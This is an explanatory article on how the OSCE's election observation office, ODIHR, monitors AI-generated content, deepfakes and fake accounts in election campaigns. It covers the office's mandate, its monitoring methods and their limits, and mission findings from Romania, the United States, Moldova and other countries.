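# How the OSCE's election observation office (ODIHR) deals with artificial intelligence in elections

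## What is ODIHR, and what can it do about AI in elections?

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), based in Warsaw, observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE has 57 member countries, which it calls participating States, in Europe, Central Asia and North America. ODIHR also reviews draft laws, monitors trials and collects data on hate crime, but elections take the largest share of its core budget. It can send a team to a country to follow the campaign, the voting and the count, and it then publishes a report with recommendations to the authorities.

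In 2025 ODIHR observed 13 elections in 13 countries, with 1,113 observers from 50 participating States. It issued 41 election reports and made 318 recommendations, according to its annual report, *Democracy and Human Rights in the OSCE* (2026). ODIHR also wrote in the report that its missions had documented widespread attempts to manipulate what people see online, through coordinated networks, automated accounts and, increasingly, AI-generated content. That sentence includes no figures or country names. Any such details would be in the reports on individual elections, whose contents depend on what each mission had the access and staff to examine.

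Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. For example, a campaign volunteer could type two lines about bus fares and get back thirty leaflets, one for each district. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. An example would be a recording, released two days before a vote, in which a mayor seems to admit to bribing voters. Inauthentic accounts are social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them or work together covertly, such as forty profiles of supposed pensioners that all praise one candidate but are run by six employees of a marketing firm. Those accounts would be inauthentic even if the employees wrote every post themselves, so an observer who finds fake accounts has not necessarily found AI.

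### A mandate from 1990

ODIHR's mandate to observe elections is based on the *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting* (1990), usually called the Copenhagen Document, which predates the public web. It is a document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the OSCE's forerunner. In paragraph 8, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed that observers "can enhance the electoral process" and invited one another's observers to their national elections, "to the extent permitted by law". The observers were not to interfere. The document's nearest reference to information technology is a promise in paragraph 9.1 not to limit access to "means of reproducing documents of any kind", which in 1990 meant machines like photocopiers.

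According to ODIHR's *Guidelines for Observation of Election Campaigns on Social Networks* (2021), the participating States have adopted no commitments specific to social networks, so online campaigns must meet the same standards as the rest of the campaign. The main standard is paragraph 7.7 of the Copenhagen Document, in which the states promise campaigning in a "fair and free atmosphere", where no administrative action, violence or intimidation stops candidates from presenting their views or voters from learning about them. The states also promise parties and candidates access to the media without discrimination (paragraph 7.8) and everyone the freedom to receive and impart information (paragraph 9.1).

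Paragraph 7.7 covers administrative action, violence and intimidation, but it does not mention deception. A deepfake that strangers post from abroad is deception, and usually not intimidation, so the paragraph applies only loosely. ODIHR relies instead on voters' right to form an opinion without undue interference. In the 2021 guidelines, it wrote that manipulative content inhibits this right and that states therefore have a duty to tackle it. But it also warned that overly broad restrictions on such content can curtail legitimate speech, which paragraph 9.1 protects.

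### From invitation to follow-up

In practice, ODIHR observes an election after the national authorities write to invite it. In principle it does not need an invitation, since the OSCE's 2010 *Election Observation Handbook* treats the Copenhagen Document as a standing one.

ODIHR staff then spend a few days in the country on a needs assessment, usually several months before the vote. They meet election officials, ministries, parties, journalists and civic groups. ODIHR calls anyone its teams interview an interlocutor. The staff ask how much people trust the process, how free the media are and what has been done about earlier recommendations. They also check that observers could travel freely, meet anyone they chose and publish their findings. They then recommend a format for the observation, or recommend sending nobody. Sending nobody can mean that the country's own institutions cope well,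 or that the election has so little real competition that observers would add nothing.

The choice of format largely determines how much of an online campaign ODIHR will see. In the table, the durations for the first three formats come from an ODIHR factsheet, and everything else comes from the handbook.

| Format | Duration | Who goes | Media monitoring | What ODIHR publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
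| Election observation mission | 6–8 weeks | Core team, long-term and short-term observers | Yes | Interim reports, preliminary statement, final report |
| Limited election observation mission | 4–6 weeks | Core team and long-term observers | Yes | Interim reports, preliminary statement, final report |
| Election assessment mission | 2–3 weeks | About a dozen analysts | Generally none | Final report |
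| Expert team | From several days before the vote until soon after it | A few specialists | No set practice | Usually nothing |

Media monitoring here means systematic analysis of election coverage in the broadcast and print media. The handbook has no equivalent rule for social media. In its 2021 guidelines, ODIHR assigned social media monitoring to the political analyst, the core team member who follows the campaign. Only the full and limited missions keep such an analyst in the country for a month or more. ODIHR's *United States of America, General Elections, 5 November 2024* (2025) records, for example, that the limited mission there followed candidates and leading politicians on X and Facebook, as well as Donald Trump's Truth Social account.

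An assessment mission also has a political analyst, but its visit is shorter and focuses on issues the needs assessment has already identified. It can examine the rules on online campaigning, but it is not designed to track dozens of accounts throughout a campaign, and an expert team is even less suited to this. If an assessment mission's report does not mention deepfakes, that is only weak evidence that none circulated.

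Even a full mission monitors only a sample of online content. In joint guidelines published by EODS, an EU-funded project supporting election observation, observer organisations acknowledged that exhaustive monitoring of online platforms is not feasible because of the speed, reach and volume of what people post.

ODIHR describes a typical mission as about 12 core team members, several dozen long-term observers and several hundred short-term ones. For example, its mission page *Serbia, Early Parliamentary Elections, 25 October 2026* listed 14 core experts in Belgrade, 30 long-term observers around the country and a plan to request 300 short-term observers. ODIHR recruits the core team itself. Participating States supply most of the other observers, but no state may provide more than a tenth of those requested. Nobody observes an election in their own country.

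The long-term observers spend weeks in the regions meeting candidates, officials and local journalists, and report to the core team in the capital. Before election day, the mission publishes one or more interim reports on the main issues so far. These reports are important for dealing with AI-generated content because they are ODIHR's regular opportunity to publish findings while voters can still use them.

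On election day, short-term observers go out in pairs to watch polling stations open, people vote and officials count. They focus on ballots and procedures, so ODIHR learns about AI almost entirely from its core team and long-term observers.

ODIHR issues its preliminary statement immediately after the vote, usually together with partners such as the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, a body of lawmakers from the participating States. In Serbia it came out the next day. The final report, which contains the recommendations, takes longer. The handbook's target is about two months after the election process ends, but the report on the US elections of 5 November 2024 is dated 11 April 2025, and the one on Hungary's election of April 2026 appeared on 30 November. Generative AI changes so fast that, after five or seven months, a recommendation may address tools that campaigns have already replaced.

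ODIHR then follows up on its assessments and recommendations, which all participating States have committed to act on promptly. It made 11 follow-up visits in 2025, and it comments on draft election laws when national authorities ask. Its public Electoral Recommendations Database tracks how far each country has carried out ODIHR's recommendations.

### What ODIHR cannot do

An ODIHR mission that finds a deepfake can describe it in a report, but it cannot order a platform to take the video down, fine the party that posted it or force anyone to disclose who paid for it. Governments made the commitments behind ODIHR's work to each other, and companies such as Meta and X are not parties to them. In the European Union, the European Commission and national regulators can make large platforms act by enforcing the Digital Services Act, which requires those platforms to assess and reduce risks, including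 risks to elections.

ODIHR's code of conduct further limits what observers can do. They may bring an irregularity to the attention of election officials, but they must not give instructions. Only the head of mission or responsible ODIHR officials may discuss findings with the press, so an observer who recognises a fake recording in the last week of a campaign cannot tell reporters. This rule is sensible, since one observer sees a tiny part of an election and a mistaken public accusation would itself affect the race, but it means that ODIHR cannot be relied on for rapid debunking.

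ODIHR's recommendations are not binding. ODIHR describes the OSCE commitments themselves as "politically binding", meaning that states took them on voluntarily and answer for them to one another rather than to a court. A recommendation is weaker still, because it is ODIHR's advice on how to meet a commitment. Governments often do not follow it. In its report on the 2024 US elections, ODIHR noted that Congress had changed little in federal election law since the previous elections and that most of its earlier recommendations remained unaddressed. ODIHR's one form of leverage is to decline to send a mission, which puts the least pressure on governments that did not want observers in the first place. The handbook lists unheeded recommendations as a possible reason for not sending one, because the new recommendations would probably repeat the old.

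### No invitation to the US midterms

A government can also keep ODIHR out by not inviting it. On 23 September 2026, ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly announced that the United States had not invited the OSCE to observe the November midterm elections. OSCE observers had been at 12 US federal elections since 2002, six of them midterms, each time by invitation. ODIHR called the decision regrettable and not in line with the Copenhagen Document. The handbook interprets paragraph 8 of that document as a standing invitation, but ODIHR still needed a written one to observe.

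The Trump administration has also pressed the OSCE to shrink its budget, according to CP24's *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026), an AFP report. In October, the White House defended the decision not to invite OSCE observers. Its spokesperson Lauren Bis said that American citizens would run and observe American elections, according to Heilprin's *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (2026). *Trump Declines OSCE Election Observers for the First Time in 24 Years* (2026), by the fact-checking site Crosscheck, reports that the State Department gave a more practical reason, which was that the OSCE should spend its "limited resources" on elections where it can have the "greatest impact".

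This leaves a gap in the evidence on AI from the country where Meta, Google, X and OpenAI have their headquarters. ODIHR's latest mission findings on AI in an American campaign date from 2024. People who spoke to that mission said the use of AI had intensified, and the mission reported that AI was often hard to detect and that platforms often failed to enforce their own rules on it. There is no ODIHR report on the 2026 campaign to compare with those findings, so nobody can use ODIHR's reports to see what two years of better tools changed.

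ODIHR never had full access to US elections. In 2024, 17 states prohibited international observers by law. Those bans affected observation of polling places far more than observation of the online campaign, which can be partly followed from ODIHR's office in Warsaw. But it is harder to interview state election officials, party staff, journalists and civic groups from there, and people in these roles told the 2024 mission that AI use was growing.

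## What does ODIHR's guidance tell observers to look for?

ODIHR's analysts monitor online campaigns using its 2021 guidelines on social networks, which were published the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ODIHR's web page for the guidelines lists no newer edition. The guidelines contain no procedure for AI-generated content, so an analyst who finds a deepfake handles it like any other content that ODIHR calls manipulative, such as a false rumour about a candidate's health.

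The guidelines cover only social networks, which are the political analyst's responsibility. The media analyst handles news websites. If a news site publishes a fabricated recording and a party then shares it on Facebook, each analyst covers part of the case, and ODIHR tells them to work together on such reposting.

### Before the campaign

Preparation starts with the needs assessment, when ODIHR's staff ask how parties and candidates intend to use social networks and outline the rules that apply. If the campaign deserves special attention, they can recommend sending two political analysts instead of one. When the mission opens, ODIHR wants it to announce that it will follow the online activities of parties, candidates and others, so campaigns know that observers are reading their official accounts.

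The political analyst then studies the law on online content, political advertising and personal data. On content, the analyst asks whether specific rules govern online campaigning, whether platforms are liable for what users post and whether the criteria for removing posts are clear. Under international standards, a state may restrict expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test. The law must clearly set out the restriction and allow for redress, the restriction must serve an accepted purpose, such as protecting other people's rights, and it must be proportionate to that purpose.

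A law on deepfakes would have to pass the same test. A ban on presenting a fabricated recording of a candidate as real might pass if it carried a modest fine and allowed a quick appeal to a court. A ban on "misleading AI content" with prison sentences probably would not, because nobody could know in advance what it covered. ODIHR cites a 2017 joint declaration in which experts on free expression from the UN, the OSCE and the Organization of American States urged states to abolish general bans on "false news".

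ODIHR limits its observers' work on personal data to the law and the institutions that enforce it, because missions are short and have few staff. Observers can find out whether the law regulates microtargeting, which means using people's data to send different messages to small groups. It is much harder to find out which messages a party sent to which voters, and generative AI makes this harder still, because a party can use it to cheaply write a separate message for every group.

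### Choosing platforms and accounts

The analyst next picks the platforms that matter most in the country, considering users' ages and languages as well as popularity. In 2021, ODIHR listed Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Odnoklassniki and VKontakte as the networks that campaigns in the OSCE area used most. The list did not include TikTok, but analysts may add platforms. ODIHR left out WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging apps, mainly because they are closed to observers and raise privacy concerns. Read literally, this exclusion covers even Telegram's public channels, which anyone can open.

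The analyst draws up a list of accounts to follow on the chosen platforms. A parliamentary election can have thousands of candidates, so the list is usually a sample. ODIHR wants it to include the government side, the opposition and parties without seats, as well as women, members of minorities and people with disabilities. ODIHR also suggests following public institutions, because officials may use their accounts to promote the governing party. The analyst can add influencers, journalists, religious leaders or trade unions, as well as accounts that become prominent during the campaign. In Hungary in 2026, the mission followed 99 political actors.

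The sample should contain only authentic accounts. The analyst may examine fake accounts that attract significant public attention, but must assess them separately. This rule keeps a mission from blaming a candidate for an impostor's posts, but it also makes the sample poorly suited to finding covert networks. Forty fake accounts posing as pensioners, each with a few hundred followers, would probably attract too little public attention to be analysed, even if together they reached many voters.

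### Recording posts

The analyst, helped by at least one national assistant, keeps a database of public posts from the selected accounts. It records whether each post is organic or paid, whether the account created or shared it, whether it encourages or discourages voting, and whether it is text, images or video. The analyst also tracks the main topics, the tone, the groups of voters addressed, and roughly how often contestants post and how people react, though ODIHR does not expect exact counts. If there is time, the analyst can search for keywords and hashtags beyond the selected accounts.

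Hate speech, misuse of public resources and manipulative content require separate, case-by-case analysis. The analyst writes a fuller description of each incident and archives it, if possible with a screenshot, because platforms and users often delete posts.

Suppose a candidate's page carries a video in which a rival appears to promise to close the local hospital. The analyst would log it as an organic video about health care with a negative tone, save it and write it up as an incident. ODIHR's list of things to record does not include how the video was made. A careful analyst could add that it looked AI-generated, but because the guidelines do not ask for this, two missions could record the same video differently, and comparing their reports would be risky.

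### Judging manipulative content

ODIHR tells observers to assess how disinformation and similar practices affect the election. It does not define disinformation for them and tells them to "refrain from providing definitions, classifications", because participating States have no common understanding of terms like "disinformation" and "incitement", which courts interpret case by case. The political analyst should not rule on whether a claim is true, but can meet leading fact-checkers, ask whether anyone obstructs their work and find out how platforms respond to their reports.

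This restraint protects ODIHR's impartiality. A mission that called a governing party's video disinformation would be taking sides in a dispute that the country's own courts might not have settled. But observers must instead assess the video's effect, which is usually harder to establish than whether it is false. In the hospital case, the analyst could ask the rival about the supposed promise and check whether television repeated it, but could not tell how many people changed their vote. ODIHR acknowledges in the same guidelines that research on how social networks influence voters has produced conflicting findings, and that the influence of malicious posts is "difficult to measure". In practice, an analyst can describe the content, its visible reach and the response of the authorities and platforms.

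### Bots, deepfakes and AI

ODIHR defines several relevant terms in the glossary of the 2021 guidelines, but has little to say about them elsewhere.

| Term | Definition in the glossary | Main uses in the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | Accounts that computer programs operate entirely | A growing means of shaping opinion and widening a campaign's reach |
| Co-ordinated inauthentic behaviour | Groups of accounts that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing | Something platforms can interfere with |
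| Deepfakes | Items made with AI from elements of existing video or audio, in which a person may appear to say or do things that never happened | An example of online violence against women |
| Artificial intelligence | Programs that learn from data to solve problems | A tool for removing content, and part of the EU's approach to disinformation |

None of the guidelines' lists of questions for analysts mentions bots, deepfakes or AI. ODIHR names one program for detecting bots, BotOrNot, in a footnote listing about a dozen tools, but gives no specific advice on how far to trust its results. It offers no method for detecting deepfakes.

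The definition of a deepfake is also dated. It covers material made from "existing video or audio files", such as a video with a real politician's face on another person's body. It applies less well to a picture of an invented crowd at a rally, or a video of a fictional nurse complaining about hospital closures. A campaign can now make either from a written description, and either could mislead voters without imitating anyone.

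ODIHR's main warning about AI in the guidelines is that AI software for removing posts "lacks contextual evaluation" and risks actions inconsistent with human rights law. In 2021, ODIHR was evidently more worried about platforms using AI to moderate campaign content than about campaigns deceiving voters with it.

### Paid advertising

Advertising leaves better records than organic content. Some platforms publish ad libraries, which are searchable archives of political advertisements that often list the sponsor's name and an estimate of the cost. ODIHR tells analysts to check whether advertisements are clearly labelled, whether all contestants can advertise on equal terms and whether the spending shown in the libraries matches what parties report to the authorities.

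The figures are often too vague for a precise comparison. ODIHR gives the example of a library that lists spending in a range of €500 to €4,999. A party that ran fifty such advertisements could have spent anywhere from €25,000 to almost €250,000. Prices are also hard to compare because many platforms sell advertising by auction, so two parties may pay different amounts.

ODIHR is interested in whether an advertisement's label identifies who paid for it. An advertisement with an entirely AI-generated video would meet that standard if its label named the payer. The guidelines include no question about whether the label should also disclose the use of AI.

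Paid content that looks organic is a bigger problem. For example, a company might pay an influencer to praise a candidate without disclosing the payment, and the post would not appear in the ad library or count toward the spending limit. ODIHR notes that hidden campaigning by outsiders often involves manipulative content. It asks analysts to report how widespread the practice is, but concedes that this "can be challenging".

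### From the database to the report

Before including a finding in the report, analysts compare what the mission saw with accounts from the people it spoke to, reports from long-term observers and the findings of other organisations. ODIHR calls this triangulation. Analysts may cite outside research only from reputable organisations and may never use it as the sole basis for a finding. They must state which platforms and accounts an assessment covers and, if they used collected data, how they obtained and analysed it. They must also check samples of any automated results by hand.

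ODIHR thinks counting can be valuable but should not be the main basis for an assessment, partly because there is no agreement on what to count. This helps explain why a mission is more likely to describe AI-generated content than to say how much of it there was.

In the hospital case, the mission would have a strong finding if its analyst had seen the video on the candidate's own page, the rival had denied making the promise, and a fact-checker had shown that the video was fabricated. The finding would be much weaker if the mission had only a journalist's statement that deepfakes were common, and the journalist could not produce one. ODIHR could mention either finding in a report, so the wording around a claim about AI is important.

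ODIHR wants each recommendation to rest on concrete findings, address an underlying cause and name who should act. Its suggested topics for recommendations include a "comprehensive and effective framework" for dealing with manipulative content, and a mission could propose rules on deepfakes under that topic.

### What the method misses

ODIHR acknowledges most of the weaknesses of social media monitoring. The volume of posts is large, and popular accounts come and go. Software can cover more posts than a person can, but many programs handle text better than images and video, which is a serious drawback when looking for deepfakes. Analysts also have no overall total to compare their findings with. If 30 of 3,000 recorded posts contained AI-generated video, that would be 1% of the sample, but the mission still would not know the share among posts from anonymous accounts it never followed.

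ODIHR does not monitor private groups and messages, partly because it cannot and partly because it chooses not to. It forbids analysts to join closed groups under an alias or through someone else, because this would compromise their neutrality and could change how members behave. In 2021 it noted that political discussion was moving into such groups. A mission would not learn of a fake recording that spread only through family chats on WhatsApp unless someone reported it.

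Platforms decide how much data observers get, and access has worsened in some respects since ODIHR wrote the guidelines. At that time, Twitter gave researchers free access to its data, and Facebook let some applicants use CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, and Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. ODIHR had warned that tools could quickly become obsolete and that companies' own reports did not follow election timetables.

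In a footnote, ODIHR says that it may be impossible to tell whether posts are "organic or computer-generated". This is the closest the guidelines come to discussing the difficulty of proving AI use. The remark is about posts in general, and better generative AI has made the problem harder. Without a label, an admission by the maker or a convincing technical analysis, an analyst often has only an impression of whether AI was used. A mission that reported such impressions as facts could wrongly discredit a genuine recording, which would help politicians who want to dismiss real evidence as fake.

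*Guidelines to observe and assess online election campaigns* (2022), which EODS published, also excludes messaging apps but covers the platform companies more closely. It is joint guidance from organisations that have endorsed the Declaration of Principles, a common code for international observers. It suggests examining whether platforms publish regular reports on suspended accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, work with fact-checkers and give researchers access to data in ways that respect privacy. It also suggests looking at any agreements between election authorities and platforms, and at whether these have worked. Observers can do much of this without proving that a particular video is fake.

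The joint guidelines also give a clearer legal reason for concern about fake accounts. The UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted the right to vote as requiring that voters can form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". The guidelines say that this should not justify arbitrary deletion of content, but that it may be a basis for discussing companies' responsibility for inauthentic accounts and the ranking of posts. Under this approach, a network of fake accounts can be a problem even if everything it posts is true.

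### Technology that election authorities use

ODIHR's *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections* covers the technology used to run elections, including voting and counting. ODIHR (2024) lists it among its publications for February 2024, and EODS (2025) describes it as an update of a 2013 handbook. The new edition adds electronic registration, the verification of voters and candidates, and cybersecurity.

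The handbook also has a detailed checklist of questions to consider when introducing such technology, according to ODIHR's *New technologies used in elections must be in line with democratic standards* (2024), an account of the handbook's presentation in Warsaw. At the presentation, Estonian election expert Priit Vinkel said election technology must respect transparency and accountability if the public is to trust it. Erton Sinani of Albania's State Election Commission called for broad consultation before introducing any new system. According to EODS, the principles that observer organisations agreed on in 2022 include secrecy, which means nobody should be able to link a ballot to a particular voter.

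ODIHR's published description of the handbook does not mention AI, but some uses of AI by election authorities would fall within the handbook's scope. For example, if a commission used AI software to compare voters' faces with their identity photographs, that would be a form of voter verification. Observers could ask whether the commission had consulted parties and the public, whether outsiders could examine the system, and who was responsible if it rejected an eligible voter. A party's deepfake on Facebook would fall outside the handbook's subject, and the 2021 guidelines remain the relevant text for such cases.

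### AI and freedom of thought

ODIHR has since written about AI at greater length, though not as instructions for observers. Its policy brief *Think Again* (2025) examines how AI and neurotechnology (devices that read or influence brain activity) affect freedom of thought. The recommendations in its executive summary are for states, and none is specific to elections. They include regulation, human rights impact assessments, training for AI developers and a stronger role for independent institutions. ODIHR's *New publication on freedom of thought launched as challenges multiply* reports that former UN Special Rapporteur Ahmed Shaheed used the launch to urge states to work with ODIHR on protecting this right, including through rules for developing and using AI.

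The brief is still relevant to campaigns because it offers a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Freedom of expression can have legal limits, while freedom of thought is generally understood to be absolute. But freedom of thought does not protect people from hearing arguments they dislike. ODIHR sets out criteria that Shaheed proposed for judging when influence goes too far: whether the person consented, whether someone concealed the influence, whether a powerful party exploited an imbalance, and whether the influence was meant to cause harm or did so.

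Under these criteria, a cartoonish AI-generated campaign video of a prime minister riding a dinosaur, published under a party's own name, would conceal nothing important. A realistic AI-generated video of the same prime minister announcing that polling stations had closed early would conceal its origin and could stop people from voting. An observer could explain this difference without defining disinformation. The criteria are less helpful with microtargeted messages, which may be accurate and openly sponsored but still exploit what a party knows about someone's fears.

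ODIHR also notes in the brief that AI used for content moderation often fails to recognise satire, and that moderation problems are worse in languages other than English, where companies have invested less. Most participating States hold their campaigns in those languages, so a platform's record in an American election may be a poor guide to how it will deal with fake content in Moldova or Georgia.

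The brief describes recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, and notes that users may not realise that people close to them see different material. This points to another gap in the observation method. A mission's analyst records what selected accounts post and can usually see likes, shares and comments, but not whose feeds a post appeared in. If two candidates each published one misleading video, the database would contain one entry for each, even if the platform had shown the first to a few hundred people and the second to half the electorate.

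## What have missions outside Hungary reported about AI-generated content and fake accounts?

In 2024, interviewees told ODIHR's observers in the United States that campaigns were using more AI. *USA 2024 general elections*, ODIHR's summary of the mission's final report, describes a campaign marred by disinformation and recommends risk management tools to help counter it. One such tool might be a written plan for responding to a fake recording of an election official, including who checks it and who tells the press. The summary does not mention AI, and the recommendation applies equally to false rumours that don't involve it.

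Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's November 2024 presidential election because of campaign finance violations and manipulation on social networks. ODIHR observed the repeat election in May 2025 and reported bots, AI-generated content and troll farms (groups of people who post under false identities, usually for pay). ODIHR published many figures on suspicious accounts in Romania, but none shows how much of the activity was automated.

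### Why Romania voted again

Călin Georgescu came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 23% of the vote. According to ODIHR's final report on the repeat election (2025), the Constitutional Court validated the result on 2 December on the grounds that there was no evidence of significant irregularities. Two days later, declassified intelligence reports described co-ordinated manipulation on social media and financial violations related to Georgescu's campaign. The court annulled the election on 6 December, after voting abroad in the second round had begun.

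TikTok later said it had removed a network of 27,217 inauthentic accounts. It said the network had mainly promoted AUR, the party of another candidate, George Simion, and had promoted Georgescu "to a smaller extent". This shows that there were many fake accounts, but not that they put Georgescu in first place. Critics from across the political spectrum complained that the authorities had revealed too little about how far the irregularities affected the vote. Moscow denied being behind the surge in online activity favouring Georgescu, according to a news report by Gladun, Wojtunik and colleagues. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's application against the annulment as inadmissible, and Romania's Central Electoral Bureau barred him from the repeat election.

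### Who was behind the fake accounts?

ODIHR sent a limited mission to the repeat election, with 13 core team members and 22 long-term observers. The mission monitored more than 60 social media accounts, including those of all candidates and the parties supporting them. The campaigns mostly used TikTok and Facebook.

The day after the first round, ODIHR and its partners issued a press release criticising "widespread inauthentic behaviour online by candidates". The full text, ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2025), contains weaker evidence than this suggests. In it, ODIHR attributed the finding to party representatives, civil society groups and media outlets, who had noted bots or troll farms and AI-generated material that amplified or suppressed candidates' content. ODIHR did not say that its own monitoring had found this, or which candidates were responsible.

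A network of fake accounts that promotes a candidate might belong to the campaign, a marketing firm, a supporter, a foreign government or even a rival. In mid-April, two candidates said that inauthentic activity, mainly from Asia, had targeted their accounts. They alleged that the aim was to make platforms penalise them for manipulation. If they were right, a candidate with thousands of fake followers could be the victim. One of them reported the activity to the authorities, who did not classify it as a cyberattack.

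Nicușor Dan beat Simion in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6% of the vote. ODIHR's *Competitive Romanian presidential run-off, but campaign marred by hostile rhetoric* (2025) said that inauthentic behaviour had continued and that reported cases had increased substantially. The increase may partly reflect better reporting, since Romanian authorities told the mission they were sending platforms more complaints, and processing them faster, as the run-off approached.

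In its final report in October, ODIHR presented the finding as its own, writing that the mission's monitoring had found widespread attempts to manipulate visibility "in favour of or against most presidential candidates". These often involved bots, troll farms and AI-generated content, which influencers spread and partisan news aggregators amplified. ODIHR also reported that the campaign featured practices Meta, TikTok and X prohibit, including unlabelled AI-generated images and fake engagement.

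This wording is fairer to the candidates because it does not assume that they were behind the activity. But ODIHR did not say how the mission identified bots or AI-generated images, or how many it found. The monitoring figures it published are mostly counts of posts and views. In the second round, Dan posted 305 times and Simion 179 times, yet Simion's top videos averaged 2.13 million views a day and Dan's 1.03 million. Fake accounts could explain some of this difference, but so could TikTok's ranking system or a more active following.

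The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) reported before the run-off that AI-generated smear campaigns were particularly targeting Dan.

### How much of the activity was automated?

ODIHR's definition of inauthentic behaviour covers networks of fake accounts whether software or people run them, so the mission could report such networks without showing that they were automated.

Outsiders usually identify networks of fake accounts from unusual patterns of activity. ODIHR cited Funky Citizens, a Romanian civil society group, which reported online behaviour inconsistent with statistical norms. For example, if a candidate's videos normally drew one comment per hundred views and a new one drew thirty, an analyst would have good reason to investigate but still would not know whether software or paid workers had written the comments.

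A commenter's location can also be a misleading sign of foreign interference. ODIHR cited an estimate by the firm Refute that 48% of TikTok comments during the campaign came from outside Romania. But the firm also estimated that 24% of adult Romanian citizens live abroad. Campaigns use social networks to reach them.

Platforms can see more than outsiders can, such as which accounts log in from the same device. They and the Romanian authorities supplied most of the figures that ODIHR published:

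| Who reported it | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 25,000 accounts removed | Fake accounts removed during the campaign |
| TikTok | About 90 accounts removed | Two covert networks that TikTok traced to Romania |
| Meta | 660 accounts removed | One network, which had spent about $177,000 on advertising |
| Interior ministry | 5,250 posts flagged | Suspected co-ordination, breaches of election law and incitement to violence |
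| ANCOM, the communications regulator | About 1,150 posts and accounts flagged | Suspected inauthentic activity |
| Civil society groups | About 5,500 posts reported | Content they considered false or misleading |

These figures do not separate automated accounts from those run by people, and they cannot be added up because several organisations may have flagged the same post. By the day of the run-off, TikTok had removed about 27% of what the authorities flagged and Meta about 60%. The low rates might mean that the platforms were slow or negligent, or that many of the flags were wrong.

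According to the ODIHR statement, the interior ministry and ANCOM announced on 2 May that they had identified AI-generated accounts that directed people to imitations of official and news websites and collected their data. ANCOM claimed that the operation aimed to increase public dissatisfaction and distrust of the authorities, not to promote anyone in particular.

Independent researchers also found AI-generated content, but their work does not show its overall share either. According to the European Journalism Observatory's *New elections in Romania*, a University of Urbino team studied eight days of Facebook activity in April, covering 1,454 accounts and 45,272 posts. Many of the posts included AI-generated images, but the researchers relied on lists from volunteers who were looking for fake accounts and similar violations, so the share of such images was probably far higher in the sample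 than on Facebook as a whole.

The Romanian group Expert Forum found that political operators had created millions of fake TikTok accounts and used AI to help generate their posts, according to SpotMedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over*. TikTok's count of 25,000 removals is far lower, either because the company missed most of the accounts or because the two counted different things. In the opinion of the political analyst Sorin Ionita, quoted by Gladun and colleagues, the networks backing parties "are bots definitely".

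### Removing real people's posts

Romania's response to the annulled election also affected genuine users. In January 2025, the government adopted an emergency ordinance requiring all written, audio and video campaign content to carry labels about political advertising, not AI. The Central Electoral Bureau issued over 6,000 decisions on complaints, which led to more than 10,500 requests to platforms to remove content. It published 3,022 of these in the last four days of the run-off campaign, and ODIHR found errors and inconsistencies in some decisions.

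Much of the trouble came from the term "political actor", which determined whose posts the rule covered. The bureau decided that a post by the prime minister calling for a candidate to withdraw was not electoral messaging. But it declared a private citizen with no party affiliation a political actor, and ruled that their post about how they intended to vote was unlawful without a label. By the first round, the bureau had ordered the removal of more than 750 posts by individuals, some of whom held no public office, according to the ODIHR statement. Several people told the mission that they had lost personal posts this way, and many avoided posting political opinions for fear of a fine.

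The bureau also flagged accounts as inauthentic without clear or consistent criteria, because the law provided none. Parties could use the system against critics or opponents. AUR filed 158 complaints, which led to the removal of 154 posts. Some people the observers spoke to thought a few individuals were submitting complaints in bulk to target specific candidates.

Meta refused to restrict some of the content and challenged the bureau's interpretation of "political actor" in court. The Bucharest Court of Appeal rejected Meta's complaints, but the High Court upheld its appeal on substantive grounds.

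The authorities accused Simion's campaign of spreading disinformation to undermine confidence in the election administration. After losing, he asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election, alleging foreign interference and false narratives that portrayed him as an extremist. The court unanimously dismissed the complaint as unfounded.

ODIHR concluded that the labelling rule had largely failed to deter disinformation and inauthentic behaviour. Someone who runs a covert network has no reason to label its posts honestly. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated campaign content would probably have the same weakness, because anonymous operators would ignore it, though parties that publish under their own names might comply.

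### Germany and Moldova in 2025

*Germany 2025 early parliamentary elections*, ODIHR's summary of its final report, reports that disinformation and foreign interference targeted the campaign for the election of 23 February 2025. The summary does not mention AI or fake accounts, and none of its key recommendations concerns online platforms. ODIHR sent only a 16-day assessment mission, so the summary is weak evidence about how much AI-generated content German voters saw.

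ODIHR had a full mission in Moldova for almost eight weeks around the September 2025 election. Its *Moldova parliamentary elections 2025*, also a summary of a final report, describes foreign interference, illicit financing, cyberattacks and widespread disinformation on social networks. It does not mention AI either, but two of its key recommendations are relevant. ODIHR asked state agencies to be more open about their work against manipulative content and to co-ordinate it better. It also suggested that parties and candidates adopt a shared code of conduct before the next elections, to clarify which campaign methods and "network attributes" count as inauthentic.

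Such a code could address the problem that Romania's electoral bureau faced. For example, parties could agree that volunteers may share a candidate's video from their own accounts but not from multiple accounts under invented names. Everyone would know the rule before the campaign began. But a code binds only those who accept it, so it would do little against foreign operators.

### Bulgaria and Serbia in 2026

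Observers of Bulgaria's election of 19 April 2026 reported gender-based attacks on women and smear campaigns, some of which involved AI-generated content, according to European Interest's *Bulgaria’s elections present genuine choices amidst high polarisation and negative rhetoric*. This news report on their preliminary findings does not identify the platforms, the victims or the people who told observers about the attacks, so the finding is much less specific than the one on Romania. ODIHR's 2021 guidelines had, however, anticipated this use of AI. Bulgaria had no regulations on online political advertising.

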